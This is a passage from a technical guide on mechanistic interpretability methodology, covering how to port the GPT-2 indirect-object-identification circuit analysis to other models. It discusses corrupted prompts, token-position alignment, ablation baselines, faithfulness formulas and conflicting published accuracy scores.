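Patching the third of these tokens would copy part of a name over "and", or "and" over part of a name. So the filter should compare the position of every template word as well as the length.

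Next, the experimenter should run the target model on the corrupted prompts alone and confirm that each corruption has the intended effect on its answer. For the IO and S2 flip, the logit difference should turn negative. For either ABC design, it should be near zero on average, and checking the two name orders separately will show whether the model is biased toward the first or the most recent name. For the name-order corruption, the answer should stay the same.

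A corruption that works in one model can fail in another. In one of MIB's multiple-choice tasks, a counterfactual changes the option labels from A, B, C and D to random letters such as E, Z, F and L. Accuracy fell only from 92% to 90% in Llama 3.1 8B, but from 100% to 70% in Gemma 2 2B and from 100% to 52% in Qwen2.5 0.5B. In nearly half of its corrupted runs, Qwen doesn't give the answer the experimenter is patching towards. A weak patching effect in Qwen could therefore come from those failed runs rather than a different circuit.

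The check also protects the faithfulness score, which in many studies measures how far a circuit moves from the corrupted score towards the clean one. Wu and Barez give an example in which Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.17 on the original question and 0.39 on the corrupted version, which was supposed to lack the key information. A circuit that scored 0.09, worse than the model on either version, received a faithfulness of 1.32, as if it had recovered more than the whole behaviour.

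A port should use at least two corruptions, because a single one may fail to reveal a component that matters. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. The head seems irrelevant if the corrupted prompt changes only "Peace", because it copies the same word in both runs, but it shows up if the prompt changes only "Nobel". Running both corruptions shows which word each component depends on.

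For IOI, a good pair of corrupted prompts is one with the IO and S2 flip and one with three new names. This follows Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to use narrow changes when searching for components and broad ones when confirming a circuit. The flip identifies the heads that track who is giving the drink, and the new names test whether the circuit is missing anything that acts before S2. A head that responds only to the new names may perform such an earlier step or may just store a name. Path patching to the induction heads can distinguish the two.

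Both corruptions should also be run on the source model, GPT-2. If the previous-token heads appear at S1+1 in both models with three new names and disappear in both with the flip, the models' results match. If the heads appear with three new names in GPT-2 but not in the target model, the choice of contrast can't explain the difference. Anyone who publishes the result should print a complete clean and corrupted pair, since readers can't tell from "ABC" alone which names changed.

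## Keeping token positions aligned

If a name in the corrupted prompt is one token longer than the name it replaces, every later word in that prompt shifts one position to the right. Code that copies activations between positions with the same index will then copy them between different words.

### One extra token

Suppose the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a new name. The table compares "Bob", which is one token, with "Emilee", which splits into Emi·lee. Positions start at zero, and the tokens at positions 0 to 8 are the same in all three prompts.

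| Position | Clean prompt | Corrupted with "Bob" | Corrupted with "Emilee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | John | Bob | Emi |
| 10 | gave | gave | lee |
| 11 | a | a | gave |
| 12 | drink | drink | a |
| 13 | to | to | drink |
| 14 | | | to |

Patching corrupted activations into the clean run at position 13, after the last layer, should reduce the logit difference to around zero with "Bob" because no name repeats. The logit difference should fall about as far with "Emilee", but because the patched vector comes from "drink", where the model is predicting a word like "to" and has little reason to prefer either name. Only the "Bob" result reflects the model's prediction of who receives the drink.

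The same mismatch can make an unrelated head look like part of the circuit. Suppose a head signals at "to" that a recipient comes next, and the name movers use this signal. With "Bob", the head's output at position 13 is nearly the same in both runs, so patching it has almost no effect. With "Emilee", the patch replaces the head's output at "to" with its output at "drink", so the name movers no longer receive the signal and the logit difference drops. Because this effect appears at the expected position, an experimenter could easily add the head to the circuit.

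A small share of such pairs can affect an average. If 20% of the pairs have an extra token and the patch lowers the logit difference by 2 in each, these pairs alone lower the average by 0.4, or 11% of GPT-2 small's usual logit difference. When Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit needed each of its heads, they described effects of at least 1% as non-trivial.

Patching in the other direction can hide a real component. A script that loops over the clean prompt's 14 positions (0 to 13) never patches position 14, where the corrupted prompt's final "to" is. The name movers act at that token, so patching their outputs would seem to restore nothing.

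Patching "gave", "a", "drink" or "to" before the first layer catches these errors. A word that occupies the same position in both runs has the same vector there, so the patch should have exactly zero effect. A nonzero effect means the positions don't match.

### Learned and rotary positions

One correction is to match positions by role, so that the "to" at position 13 in the clean prompt receives activations from the "to" at position 14 in the corrupted prompt. The position numbers still differ, and the effect of this depends on how the model represents position.

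GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's vector before the first layer. The corrupted "to" therefore carries the vector for position 14, and patching at an early layer copies that vector into position 13 of the clean run. A previous-token head would then likely attend to position 13, the final token itself, instead of "drink" at position 12.

Pythia and Llama use rotary positions, which add nothing to the residual stream. Instead, each attention head rotates its queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. A query describes what the current position is looking for, and a key describes what an earlier position offers. For a query q at position m and a key k at position n, the attention score before scaling is

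(Rₘq) · (Rₙk) = q · Rₙ₋ₘk

where Rₘ is the rotation for position m. Only the distance between the positions affects the rotation in the final expression. If the experimenter copies a residual-stream vector from position 14 to position 13, the next layer rotates its query and key for position 13. A previous-token head would then look in the right place.

Misaligned token positions can still affect patching in models with rotary embeddings. The copied vector contains whatever earlier heads wrote when some tokens were one position farther apart. Code that copies queries or keys after the rotation also copies their old positions.

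The location of the extra token matters too. If it comes before both mentions of the subject, S1 and S2, both shift by one position and the distance between them stays the same. In a rotary model, the effect of position on the attention score between them doesn't change, but GPT-2 adds different position vectors to both tokens. If the extra token falls between S1 and S2, the distance grows by one in both kinds of model.

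A role-matched patch could therefore have an extra effect in GPT-2 but not in Llama, even if both models perform the task the same way. The experimenter can measure this effect with two prompts that differ only in a neutral opening word, such as "When Mary and John…" and "So when Mary and John…". Patching between matching words after the opening should barely change the answer. If the answer changes more than that, the shift in position is a likely cause. Wang and colleagues found almost no change when they tested longer openings, but they tested only the outputs of the S-inhibition heads.

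### Why the IOI circuit is exposed

The S-inhibition heads send a signal that reduces the name mover heads' attention to one of the names, identified partly by its position. A patch that disturbs this signal can change the answer even when both prompts contain the right names.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows how much GPT-2 small's choice of name depends on position information. The paper searched the residual stream at the last token, just after the S-inhibition heads, for a single direction that carries this information. It then replaced the activation along that direction with its value from a prompt whose first two names were in the opposite order, and the model switched to the wrong name in 74.8% of cases. Replacing the whole residual stream at the same point switched it in 54.8%.

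These prompts had equal lengths, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of an extra token. An extra token between S1 and S2 could weaken the signal if the signal encodes the distance between them, but not if it encodes the order of the names. Either is possible, so an IOI dataset should keep that distance fixed within each template and name order.

Rotary models may also have to produce the signal differently. Wang and colleagues describe the duplicate-token heads as writing the position of the earlier mention, but they didn't check whether these heads copy it from GPT-2's position vectors. If they do, Pythia and Llama can't use the same method, because their residual streams contain no position vectors. An experimenter could then find different duplicate-token heads in Llama even with perfectly aligned prompts.

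### Discarding unequal pairs

The four common remedies solve different parts of the problem. The two prompts in a pair can differ in token length, or they can match each other but differ in length from the prompts in other pairs.

| Remedy | Unequal lengths within a pair | Unequal lengths across the dataset | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard unequal pairs | Removes them | Remain | Fewer and less varied words |
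| Pad the shorter prompt | Aligns words on one side of the extra token | Aligns the ends of prompts | Position numbers can still differ |
| Patch only a word's last token | Gives each word one matching position | Does the same | Misses information in earlier tokens |
| Group tokens into labelled spans | Still needs another remedy | Combines scores by role | Hides differences within a span |

How much data we lose by discarding pairs depends on how many words the corruption changes. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how language models still reach the right answer when part of the prompt is damaged. They tested five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on question-answering tasks and corrupted the prompts by deleting words, replacing them with function words like "the", scrambling their letters, or inserting irrelevant sentences.

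They used only replacement and misspelling for patching, because deletions and insertions change the prompt's length. They also excluded any example whose clean and corrupted versions had different token counts. This exclusion was necessary because replacement can also change the length. For example, replacing a three-token word with "the" removes two tokens. The paper is inconsistent about this, describing replacement as preserving length in one part and listing it among the corruptions that change length in another.

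A filter that discards pairs with mismatched token lengths removes many more prompts when a corruption changes many words. If each word has a 90% chance of being one token and the corruption replaces 20 words with one-token function words, all 20 original words will be single tokens in only about 12% of prompts. IOI changes at most three names, so the filter removes far fewer of its pairs.

Garg and Beck found that patching had its largest effects at the damaged words in early layers and at undamaged positions in later ones. This pattern probably doesn't come from the filter, because they also found it in a small model they trained on number sequences. They gave that model's tokenizer a single token for every integer up to 13,000, so replacing one number with another never changed the number of tokens.

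### Padding the shorter prompt

Left padding adds filler tokens to the start of the shorter prompt, so both prompts end at the same position. In the "Emilee" example, one filler token moves the clean "to" from position 13 to 14. This aligns "gave a drink to" in the two prompts but misaligns everything from "When" to the comma. Counting positions backwards from the end of each prompt gives the same alignment, so both methods suit experiments that patch only after the changed name.

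The interpretability team at Google DeepMind used left padding in its study of how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. A reader who asked about the padding tokens in one diagram was told, as a guess, that the team had padded the prompts and blocked attention to the padding because some athletes' names had two tokens and others had three or more. The reader was also told that the padding was unnecessary, because the team could have kept only two-token names.

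Blocking attention to the filler doesn't determine whether the code counts it when numbering positions. In GPT-2, if the code counts the filler, every word in the padded prompt gets a different position vector than it had without the filler. If the code skips the filler, the "to" in the clean prompt keeps the vector for position 13, while the "to" in the corrupted prompt has the vector for position 14. In a rotary model, filler at the start shifts all the real tokens equally, so the attention scores between them don't change as long as attention to the filler is blocked.

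Another problem with Pythia is that it uses the same token for padding, beginning-of-sequence and end-of-text. Code that blocks every token with that ID will also block a beginning-of-sequence token that the experimenter added on purpose. Google DeepMind found that several of the most important heads attend to the beginning-of-sequence token when they don't attend to the athlete's name, so blocking it could change their behaviour.

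### Patching the last token of a word

Another approach is to patch only one token of each word, usually the last, since no earlier token can represent the whole word.

The athlete study gives some support for this. In Pythia 2.8B, the first two layers gather the parts of an athlete's name at its last token. Removing the attention heads' contributions from the third layer onwards during the sport lookup lowered accuracy only slightly. The heads with the largest direct effect on the answer then read mostly from that last token.

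The method can still miss part of the computation. One of the study's key heads sometimes attended to the second-to-last token of a name. The team suggests the model recognises some athletes before their names are complete, such as after four of five tokens. When the team replaced the later part of the model with a simple readout from the final token of the name, accuracy fell from 100% to 98%, partly for this reason.

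In the first layers, patching "lee" but not "Emi" also mixes two names. For IOI, the last token is a sensible choice for S2 but a poor one for the indirect object, because the name movers have to copy that name's first token.

### Grouping tokens into spans

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* assigns tokens to labelled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", and treats each span as one position. "War" and "Black Plague" can then have the same role, which makes it possible to combine scores from prompts of different lengths. The spans don't align a clean prompt with a corrupted prompt of a different length, because the method still takes each corrupted activation from the same token position as the clean one.

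The paper builds on edge attribution patching, the fast approximation that MIB also includes. For a connection, or edge, from component u to component v, the estimated effect of patching on the score M is

g(u→v) ≈ (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (gradient of M at v's input)

The gradient measures how much a small change in v's input would change M. Automated methods usually add up an edge's scores over all token positions before deciding whether it belongs in the circuit. If an edge scores 0.5 at S2 and −0.5 at END, the total is zero and the edge looks irrelevant.

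One experiment measured how often cancellation between positions matters for IOI in GPT-2 small. It ranked the edges once by adding absolute scores, which can't cancel, and once by adding signed scores across positions and then taking absolute values. Of the edges in the top 1%, 17.1% differed between the two rankings. In a control that applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the data, only 3.9% differed.

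Adding scores across positions can also overrate edges with small effects at many positions. Ranking edges by summed absolute scores instead of by their largest score at any position changed 17.5% of the top 1% of edges, against 3.6% in the control. This makes the usual method risky for comparing models, because a tokenizer that splits words into more pieces can spread the same effect over more positions.

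Position-aware edge attribution patching keeps a separate score for each position. It also has to score edges between positions, because attention heads move information from one token to another. Suppose a head at END reads from S2. The method does the following:

1. Replace one of the head's inputs with its corrupted version: the value at S2 (the content the head copies), the key at S2, or the query at END.
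2. Recompute the head's output. Changing the value alters what the head copies, while changing the key or query alters where it attends.
3. Multiply the change in output by the gradient of M at that output.

To combine prompts, the method adds the scores of all token-level edges between two spans, then averages over the N prompts:

g(A→B) = (1/N) Σ over prompts [Σ g(i→j) for tokens i in A and j in B]

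For example, suppose S2 is "John" in one prompt, with a score of 0.4 for its edge to END. In another prompt it is "Emilee", with scores of 0.1 from "Emi" and 0.5 from "lee". The span-level score is (0.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.5.

The method then builds a circuit by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the connected edge with the largest absolute score. To test the circuit on a prompt, it maps each span-level edge back to every token-level edge it stands for and ablates all other edges. The edge from S2 to END becomes one token-level edge when S2 is "John" and two when S2 is "Emilee". Circuit size therefore varies between prompts, and the reported size is an average.

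On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, position-aware circuits were about as faithful as ordinary circuits but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. For IOI, spans must appear in the same order in every prompt, so ABBA and BABA prompts were analysed separately. A single span covering both S1 and the indirect object would allow the two prompt types to be combined, but it would mix the two names that the circuit has to distinguish.

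### Choosing the spans for a new model

Scores can still cancel within a span, so its boundaries matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, designed spans from sample prompts. For the greater-than task, it put all four digits of the start year into one span, and the smaller circuits built from that design were less faithful than those built from human-designed spans. When Claude was also given the tokens that most affected GPT-2's answer, it separated the century from the last two digits, as the human design did.

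For IOI, the human-designed spans came from the roles that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2. On Llama-3-8B, the circuit's top next token matched the full model's slightly more often with Claude's spans than with the human-designed ones. The authors suggest that spans designed for GPT-2 may not suit how Llama performs the task, and recommend designing spans for each model.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The procedure was repeated three times, and the paper's appendix reports no significant difference on Llama between Claude's spans and the human-designed ones. All the span-based circuits did better than those that ignored position. This result supports tracking position in Llama, but it doesn't show that Llama divides the sentence into different roles from GPT-2.

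The GPT-2 roles are therefore a reasonable starting point for an IOI port. The experimenter can discard pairs whose names differ in token count and use spans for places and objects, which may be one token in one prompt and two in another. The experimenter can then repeat the analysis with spans based on the tokens that most affect the target model's answer. Comparing the two results would show whether the circuit depends on the GPT-2 roles.

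## Choosing the ablation baseline and scaling the score

Measuring a circuit's faithfulness requires removing the components outside it. Later layers still read from these components, so each component needs a replacement value, called the ablation baseline. The choice of baseline can change the circuit's measured faithfulness even when the model and prompts stay the same.

### Five replacements

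At the end of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a name-mover head outputs the information that the next word is a name and that the name is "Mary". Replacing this output with zeros removes both pieces of information. Replacing it with the head's average output over prompts with other names removes "Mary" but keeps the information that a name comes next. Replacing it with the head's output from a prompt in which Mary gives the drink changes "Mary" to "John".

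| Replacement | What it removes | What it needs from the rebuilt prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The component's whole output | Nothing |
| Mean over a reference dataset | Whatever varies across the dataset | The same role at each averaged position |
| Activation from a corrupted prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Aligned pairs with the intended contrast |
| Activation from a run with noise on the embeddings | Much of the information about the noised tokens | A list of tokens to noise |
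| Learned constant | Whatever varies between prompts | Task prompts to train the constant on |

Zero is the only replacement value that doesn't depend on the prompts. Wang and colleagues rejected it because it is arbitrary, because later components may rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset, and because it gave noisy results in practice. Model families may also differ in how much they rely on such offsets, so zeroing could do more damage in one family than in another.

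The learned constant comes from Li and Janson's optimal ablation, which uses the fixed value that reduces the model's performance least. Mueller and colleagues approximated it by training the replacement vectors to minimise the model's prediction error on the task. The constant therefore depends on the rebuilt prompts as well as the model, and computing it becomes too slow for larger models.

### Noise against swapped tokens

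The usual advice to swap tokens rather than add noise comes largely from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), which compares two ways to corrupt a prompt. One adds random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, scaled to three standard deviations of the model's token embeddings. The other swaps the key tokens for similar ones of equal length.

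For IOI, they used 500 prompts and corrupted only the second mention of the subject, S2, by either adding noise to it or replacing it with the indirect object. They then restored each attention head's clean output in turn and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

| Corruption | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
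| Swapped token | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Swapped token | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

All these heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, but both methods missed two of the circuit's three name movers. Noise also gave the wrong sign for head 0.10. This duplicate-token head normally helps by attending from S2 back to S1, but that attention largely disappeared when noise was added to S2.

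The name movers also behaved abnormally under noise. On clean prompts, they gave the indirect object 0.58 of their attention. Swapping S2 kept this pattern, with the two names' roles exchanged. With noise, they gave 0.26 to the indirect object and 0.21 to the first mention of the subject. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean values recovered the full logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is the clean score) but only 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda tentatively suggest that noise puts the model into states that did not occur in training.

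Their second dataset has 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The two prompts in each pair have the same length in GPT-2's tokenizer. In GPT-2 XL, they restored MLP outputs at the last token of the subject, five layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, in line with earlier claims about where the model recalls facts. Swapping tokens produced no clear peak. Across window sizes, the largest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with swapping.

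Swapping sometimes gives a sharper peak than noise, however. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, swapping's peak was up to four times sharper for addition and subtraction. The two methods nearly matched for multiplication.

The metric changed the results too. After a swap, the indirect object had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by much more than that. Detecting a harmful head required a drop of about 0.027. Head 11.10 lowered the probability by 0.022, so it went undetected, although it was detected with the logit difference. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names, the probability fell to 0.0005 and the probability metric missed both negative name movers. A target model that gives the name a lower probability could therefore seem to lack these heads when it has them.

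On the factual prompts, the metric also affected how important the subject's last token seemed. After a swap, the summed patching effect at that token was 4.33 times the sum at the subject's middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Anyone who patches only the last token of each word should therefore check that choice with the logit difference.

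Zhang and Nanda recommend swapped tokens and the logit difference, but they allow noise where the tokens can't be aligned. Their greater-than results are a reason to avoid noise even when names split into two tokens. Replacing the start year's last two digits with 01 and scoring by logit difference identified heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 and 10.4, the first four of which Hanna and colleagues had also found. Noise missed 6.9 and 8.11, added 0.9 and 8.10, and marked three other heads as harmful. Noise also provides no wrong answer to score against, so Zhang and Nanda had to take one from the swapped prompt.

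MIB follows both recommendations by taking replacement activations from corrupted prompts and scoring with the logit difference. But *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and found that the one that reproduced less of the model's behaviour could get the better faithfulness score, even when the replacement activations came from other prompts.

### Averages that mix roles

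Wang and colleagues averaged over three-name prompts because every ordinary IOI prompt repeats a name. An average over ordinary prompts would have preserved the signal that a name is a duplicate, which is part of what the circuit has to compute.

They also averaged each template separately, because the word at a given position can be a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. Averaging across templates would blur the grammatical information that the replacement is supposed to preserve.

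Rebuilt prompts can have this problem again, even within a single template. Suppose each of the three names has a 10% chance of being two tokens. In the drink sentence, position 13 then holds the final "to" in 72.9% of the reference prompts, "drink" in 24.3%, "a" in 2.7% and "gave" in 0.1%. More than a quarter of the average that replaces a head's output at "to" therefore comes from other words. If the removed heads normally signal that a name comes next, the average weakens that signal. The circuit can then score lower even though it contains every head that identifies the right name.

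Arithmetic prompts have the same problem in models that split numbers into digits. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) replaces the activations of MLP neurons outside an arithmetic circuit with their mean at each token position. In Llama 3, "7 + 64 =" and "27 + 64 =" have the same number of tokens, so their positions match. In Qwen2.5, the second token is the plus sign in "7 + 64 =" and a digit in "27 + 64 =", so the mean would mix activations from an operator and a number.

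The simplest solution is to average only over prompts whose roles occupy the same positions. If that leaves too few prompts, the experimenter can average by role instead, so that the mean for END comes only from final tokens. In GPT-2, this still mixes different position embeddings.

Another option is to average over all positions, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does for each head's activations across 96 IOI prompts. This avoids alignment errors, but the replacement at END then comes mostly from activations at other positions. The average also includes any beginning-of-sequence token unless the code excludes it.

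*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that mean ablation leads to much more complete circuits than activation patching. This may be because of components like the previous-token heads just after S1. Patching can't reveal these heads when the paired prompts differ only at S2. A mean over many such prompts mixes different names at the heads' position, which removes the information they carry. A circuit that leaves them out then shows up as incomplete.

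### How much the score can change

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the IOI circuit that had scored 87%, varying the replacement and several other choices.

| Choice | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Activations from single three-name prompts instead of a mean | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads |
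| Removing single connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Ablating at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| More prompts in the mean | Steadily higher |
| BABA prompts instead of ABBA | Higher |
| Averaging each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the averages | Substantially higher |

Removing a head changes what every later component receives from it, while removing a connection changes the input to only one. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by removing heads. Miller and colleagues instead removed connections at the specified positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, and got a median score well over 100%.

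The order of averaging and dividing matters because some prompts have a very small logit difference. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

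The gap between baselines was also large for the circuit from Google DeepMind's study of athletes in Pythia 2.8B. The model chooses among three sports, so guessing gives 33% accuracy, and replacing every component with its mean gives about the same. Replacing every component with activations from a corrupted prompt gives 0%, because that prompt always names an athlete from a different sport. The circuit also fell to 0% with corrupted activations. Miller and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the study, which set out to locate factual recall rather than find a full circuit.

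A toy model shows that the right circuit can depend on the baseline. The model computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and its designers know exactly how it works. One connection carries only position information, which is the same for every input. Zeroing that connection breaks the model, but replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing. Miller and colleagues tested three automated search methods that used activations from other inputs. The methods seemed to make mistakes when their results were compared with the zero-ablation circuit, but all three were perfect when the reference circuit used the same kind of replacement as the search.

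Later results show that the baseline can affect some models more than others. MIB searches for circuits of ten sizes and measures how far their faithfulness is from 1 on average, so lower scores are better. The table shows its IOI results for edge attribution patching. Only the search baseline varies, since Mueller and colleagues tested every circuit with corrupted activations.

| Baseline used in the search | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
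|---|---|---|
| Corrupted activations | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Learned constant | 0.30 | 0.16 |

GPT-2 has better circuits than Qwen2.5 when the baseline is corrupted activations, but worse ones when it is a mean or a learned constant. An experimenter who used only one baseline could mistake its effect for a difference between the models. Mueller and colleagues expected corrupted activations to do best because the test also used them. In a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, the mean was slightly better than corrupted activations at identifying the true connections (0.78 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect).

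*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured how well removing heads one at a time identifies GPT-2 small's backup heads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, zero ablation scored 0.60, corrupted-style resampling 0.69, noise 0.70 and mean ablation 0.75. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) also found that faithfulness varied more with zero ablation than with mean ablation. In Llama-3B, one comparison set of heads preserved accuracy well when everything else was zeroed, but removing that set did much less damage than removing the circuit.

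Some findings don't depend on the baseline. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts whose examples teach a model to add one to every sum. Removing a set of heads returned the model to ordinary addition, whether the baseline was zeros, means or activations chosen for each prompt. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used zeros to study circuits in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, and their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with means. Both studies removed the important components and kept the rest. Faithfulness tests usually remove far more of the model, so the baseline has more influence.

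### The empty circuit

A faithfulness score also needs a zero point. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, so their zero point is a model with no preference between the names. Mueller and colleagues instead measure from the score that remains when every component is ablated:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the task score, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component has its replacement value. A circuit that does no better than the empty one scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1.

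Suppose the full model scores 4 and the circuit scores 3. The result depends on the empty circuit:

| m(∅) | Calculation | f |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (3 − 2) / (4 − 2) | 0.50 |
| 0 | (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) | 0.75 |
| −3 | (3 + 3) / (4 + 3) | 0.86 |

In IOI, the empty circuit should score near 0 if the corrupted prompts use three unrelated names, and strongly negative if they exchange the giver and the recipient. A score of 2 could come from a corruption that often fails to change the model's answer.

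In practice, changing the baseline also changes m(C), because the components outside the circuit now have different values. Suppose the circuit always recovers three quarters of the distance from the empty score to the full score. Then m(C) would be 3.5, 3 and 2.25 in the three cases, and f would be 0.75 each time. The simpler ratio m(C) / m(N) would fall from 0.88 to 0.56. Subtracting the empty score can therefore remove a misleading difference as well as create one. Real circuits may not recover a constant fraction, especially when backup heads respond to the removal of others.

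For greater-than, the empty score depends on which start years are in the dataset. When all activations come from "1701", the empty score is high for early start years and low for late ones. GPT-2's circuit had a probability difference of 0.727, against 0.817 for the full model. If the empty score were 0.5, f would be 0.72, and if it were −0.5, f would be 0.93. Rebuilding the year list can therefore change f even if the model stays the same.

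The formula becomes unstable when the full and empty scores are close. An error of 0.1 in m(C) changes f by 0.025 when the two scores differ by 4, but by 0.25 when they differ by 0.4. Rai and colleagues found that 125 of their 817 scores fell outside the range from 0 to 1, with extremes of −0.85 and 2.49. A target model that barely performs the rebuilt task is likely to produce such values.

Published scores don't all use this formula. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts the empty score, divides the averages, and uses mean activations as replacements. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) also subtracts the empty score, but it uses corrupted activations and computes the ratio for each prompt before averaging. *The Validation Gap* (2025) also averages per-prompt ratios, but doesn't subtract the empty score. All three papers call the result faithfulness.

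### Making two models' scores comparable

A comparison between models should use the same procedure for both:

- the same kind of replacement and, for a mean, the same number of reference prompts with matching roles
- the same contrast between clean and corrupted prompts, and the same rule for choosing the wrong answer
- the same mix of templates, name orders and start years
- the same choice between removing heads and removing connections, and between all positions and specific ones
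- the same formula and order of averaging
- circuits that make up a similar share of each model's connections, since larger circuits can keep more of the score

The full and empty scores depend on the model, so they can't be held fixed. The experimenter should therefore report m(N), m(C) and m(∅) alongside f. Suppose a circuit scores 3 in a model with an empty score of 0 and a full score of 4, and another scores 1.25 in a model with an empty score of −1 and a full score of 2. Both circuits recover 75% of the distance, so f is the same, but the second full model has a much weaker preference for the right answer.

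The test is also worth repeating with a second baseline. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), for example, tests fixed sets of heads under removal and under patching in both directions. For an IOI port, the experimenter could use both a mean over three-name prompts and activations from prompts that swap the giver and the recipient. If GPT-2's circuit scores higher than the target model's with one baseline and lower with the other, the scores don't support a claim that either model's circuit is more faithful.

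## Telling a difference between models from an artefact of the prompts

Comparing circuits makes sense only if both models perform the task on the prompts used. Even for GPT-2 small, the model in which the IOI circuit was first described, published scores on the task range from 13% to 99.3%.

### GPT-2 small's published scores

| Source | Prompts | A prompt counts as correct if | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
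| Wang and colleagues | 100,000, from 15 templates | The indirect object outranks the subject | 99.3% |
| *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* | The same templates, ABBA order | The model predicts the indirect object | 92.5% |
| *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* | The same templates, BABA order | The model predicts the indirect object | 87.1% |
| Mueller and colleagues | MIB's public test set | The model generates the indirect object | 92% |
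| *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* | 300, from 4 templates | The first word generated is the indirect object | 79.7% |
| Xu | One template, 42 names | The indirect object outranks the subject | 57% |
| Xu | One template, 42 names | The indirect object is the top next token | 13% |

Different metrics probably explain the gap between 99.3% and the scores around 90%. The 99.3% is the share of prompts where the model ranks the right name above the other name, while the lower scores count only prompts where the right name ranks above every other token in the vocabulary. Wang and colleagues measured an average probability of 49% for the indirect object, so a word like "the" could be the most likely token on some prompts.

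GPT-2 scored only 79.7% mainly because of one object, "the keys". In 45 of the 300 prompts, someone gives "the keys" to someone else, and GPT-2 failed on 42 of them. It got 236 of the other 255 right, or 92.5%, which matches the scores from other studies. In every new set of prompts generated with a different random seed, GPT-2 failed on at least 75% of the "keys" prompts.

The scoring doesn't show whether GPT-2 chose the wrong name on these prompts. "The keys to the" is a common phrase, so the model may have produced "the" while still ranking the right name above the wrong one. Either way, adding or dropping one object can change the source model's accuracy by 13 percentage points, so anyone porting the experiment should report accuracy for each object.

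### The unexplained 13%

Xu's 57% is harder to explain than the 13%, because guessing between two names would score 50%. Xu attributes the result to GPT-2's size and gives no other cause, but the other studies found that the same model does the task well, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

Whatever the cause, it has to affect GPT-2 but not Pythia 1B, which ranked the right name first on 90.4% of Xu's prompts. One candidate is that some words split in GPT-2, since Xu's single-token check covered only the tokenizers of Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE. Suppose that a split name reduces GPT-2 to guessing, and that it scores 99.3% on all other prompts. The share s of affected prompts would then have to satisfy

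0.5s + 0.993(1 − s) = 0.57

which gives s ≈ 0.86. Each prompt contains two different names, so about 26 of the 42 names would have to split. That is unlikely for a list of names that are single tokens in three other models.

Other candidates are easy to test:

- The code may have given GPT-2 token numbers from another tokenizer, so that the model read nonsense. Decoding the numbers with GPT-2's tokenizer would reveal this.
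- A few split words may have made the prompts unequal in length, while the code read every prediction from the same position. Printing the token at that position would show whether it is always "to".
- The code may have looked up GPT-2's answer tokens without their leading space. The ten most probable next tokens would then include the right name in a different form.
- The model's weights or settings may differ from those in the other studies.

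The best first test is to score the original IOI prompts with Xu's code. If GPT-2 scores about 99%, the model loaded correctly and the problem is in the new prompts or how the code handles them. If it still scores about 57%, the new words aren't the cause.

A near-chance score from the model in which the circuit was discovered is a reason to look for a fault before running any ablations. Xu instead concluded that small models can't serve as a sanity check for IOI, and compared only the three larger models.

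### What the metric changes in OLMoE

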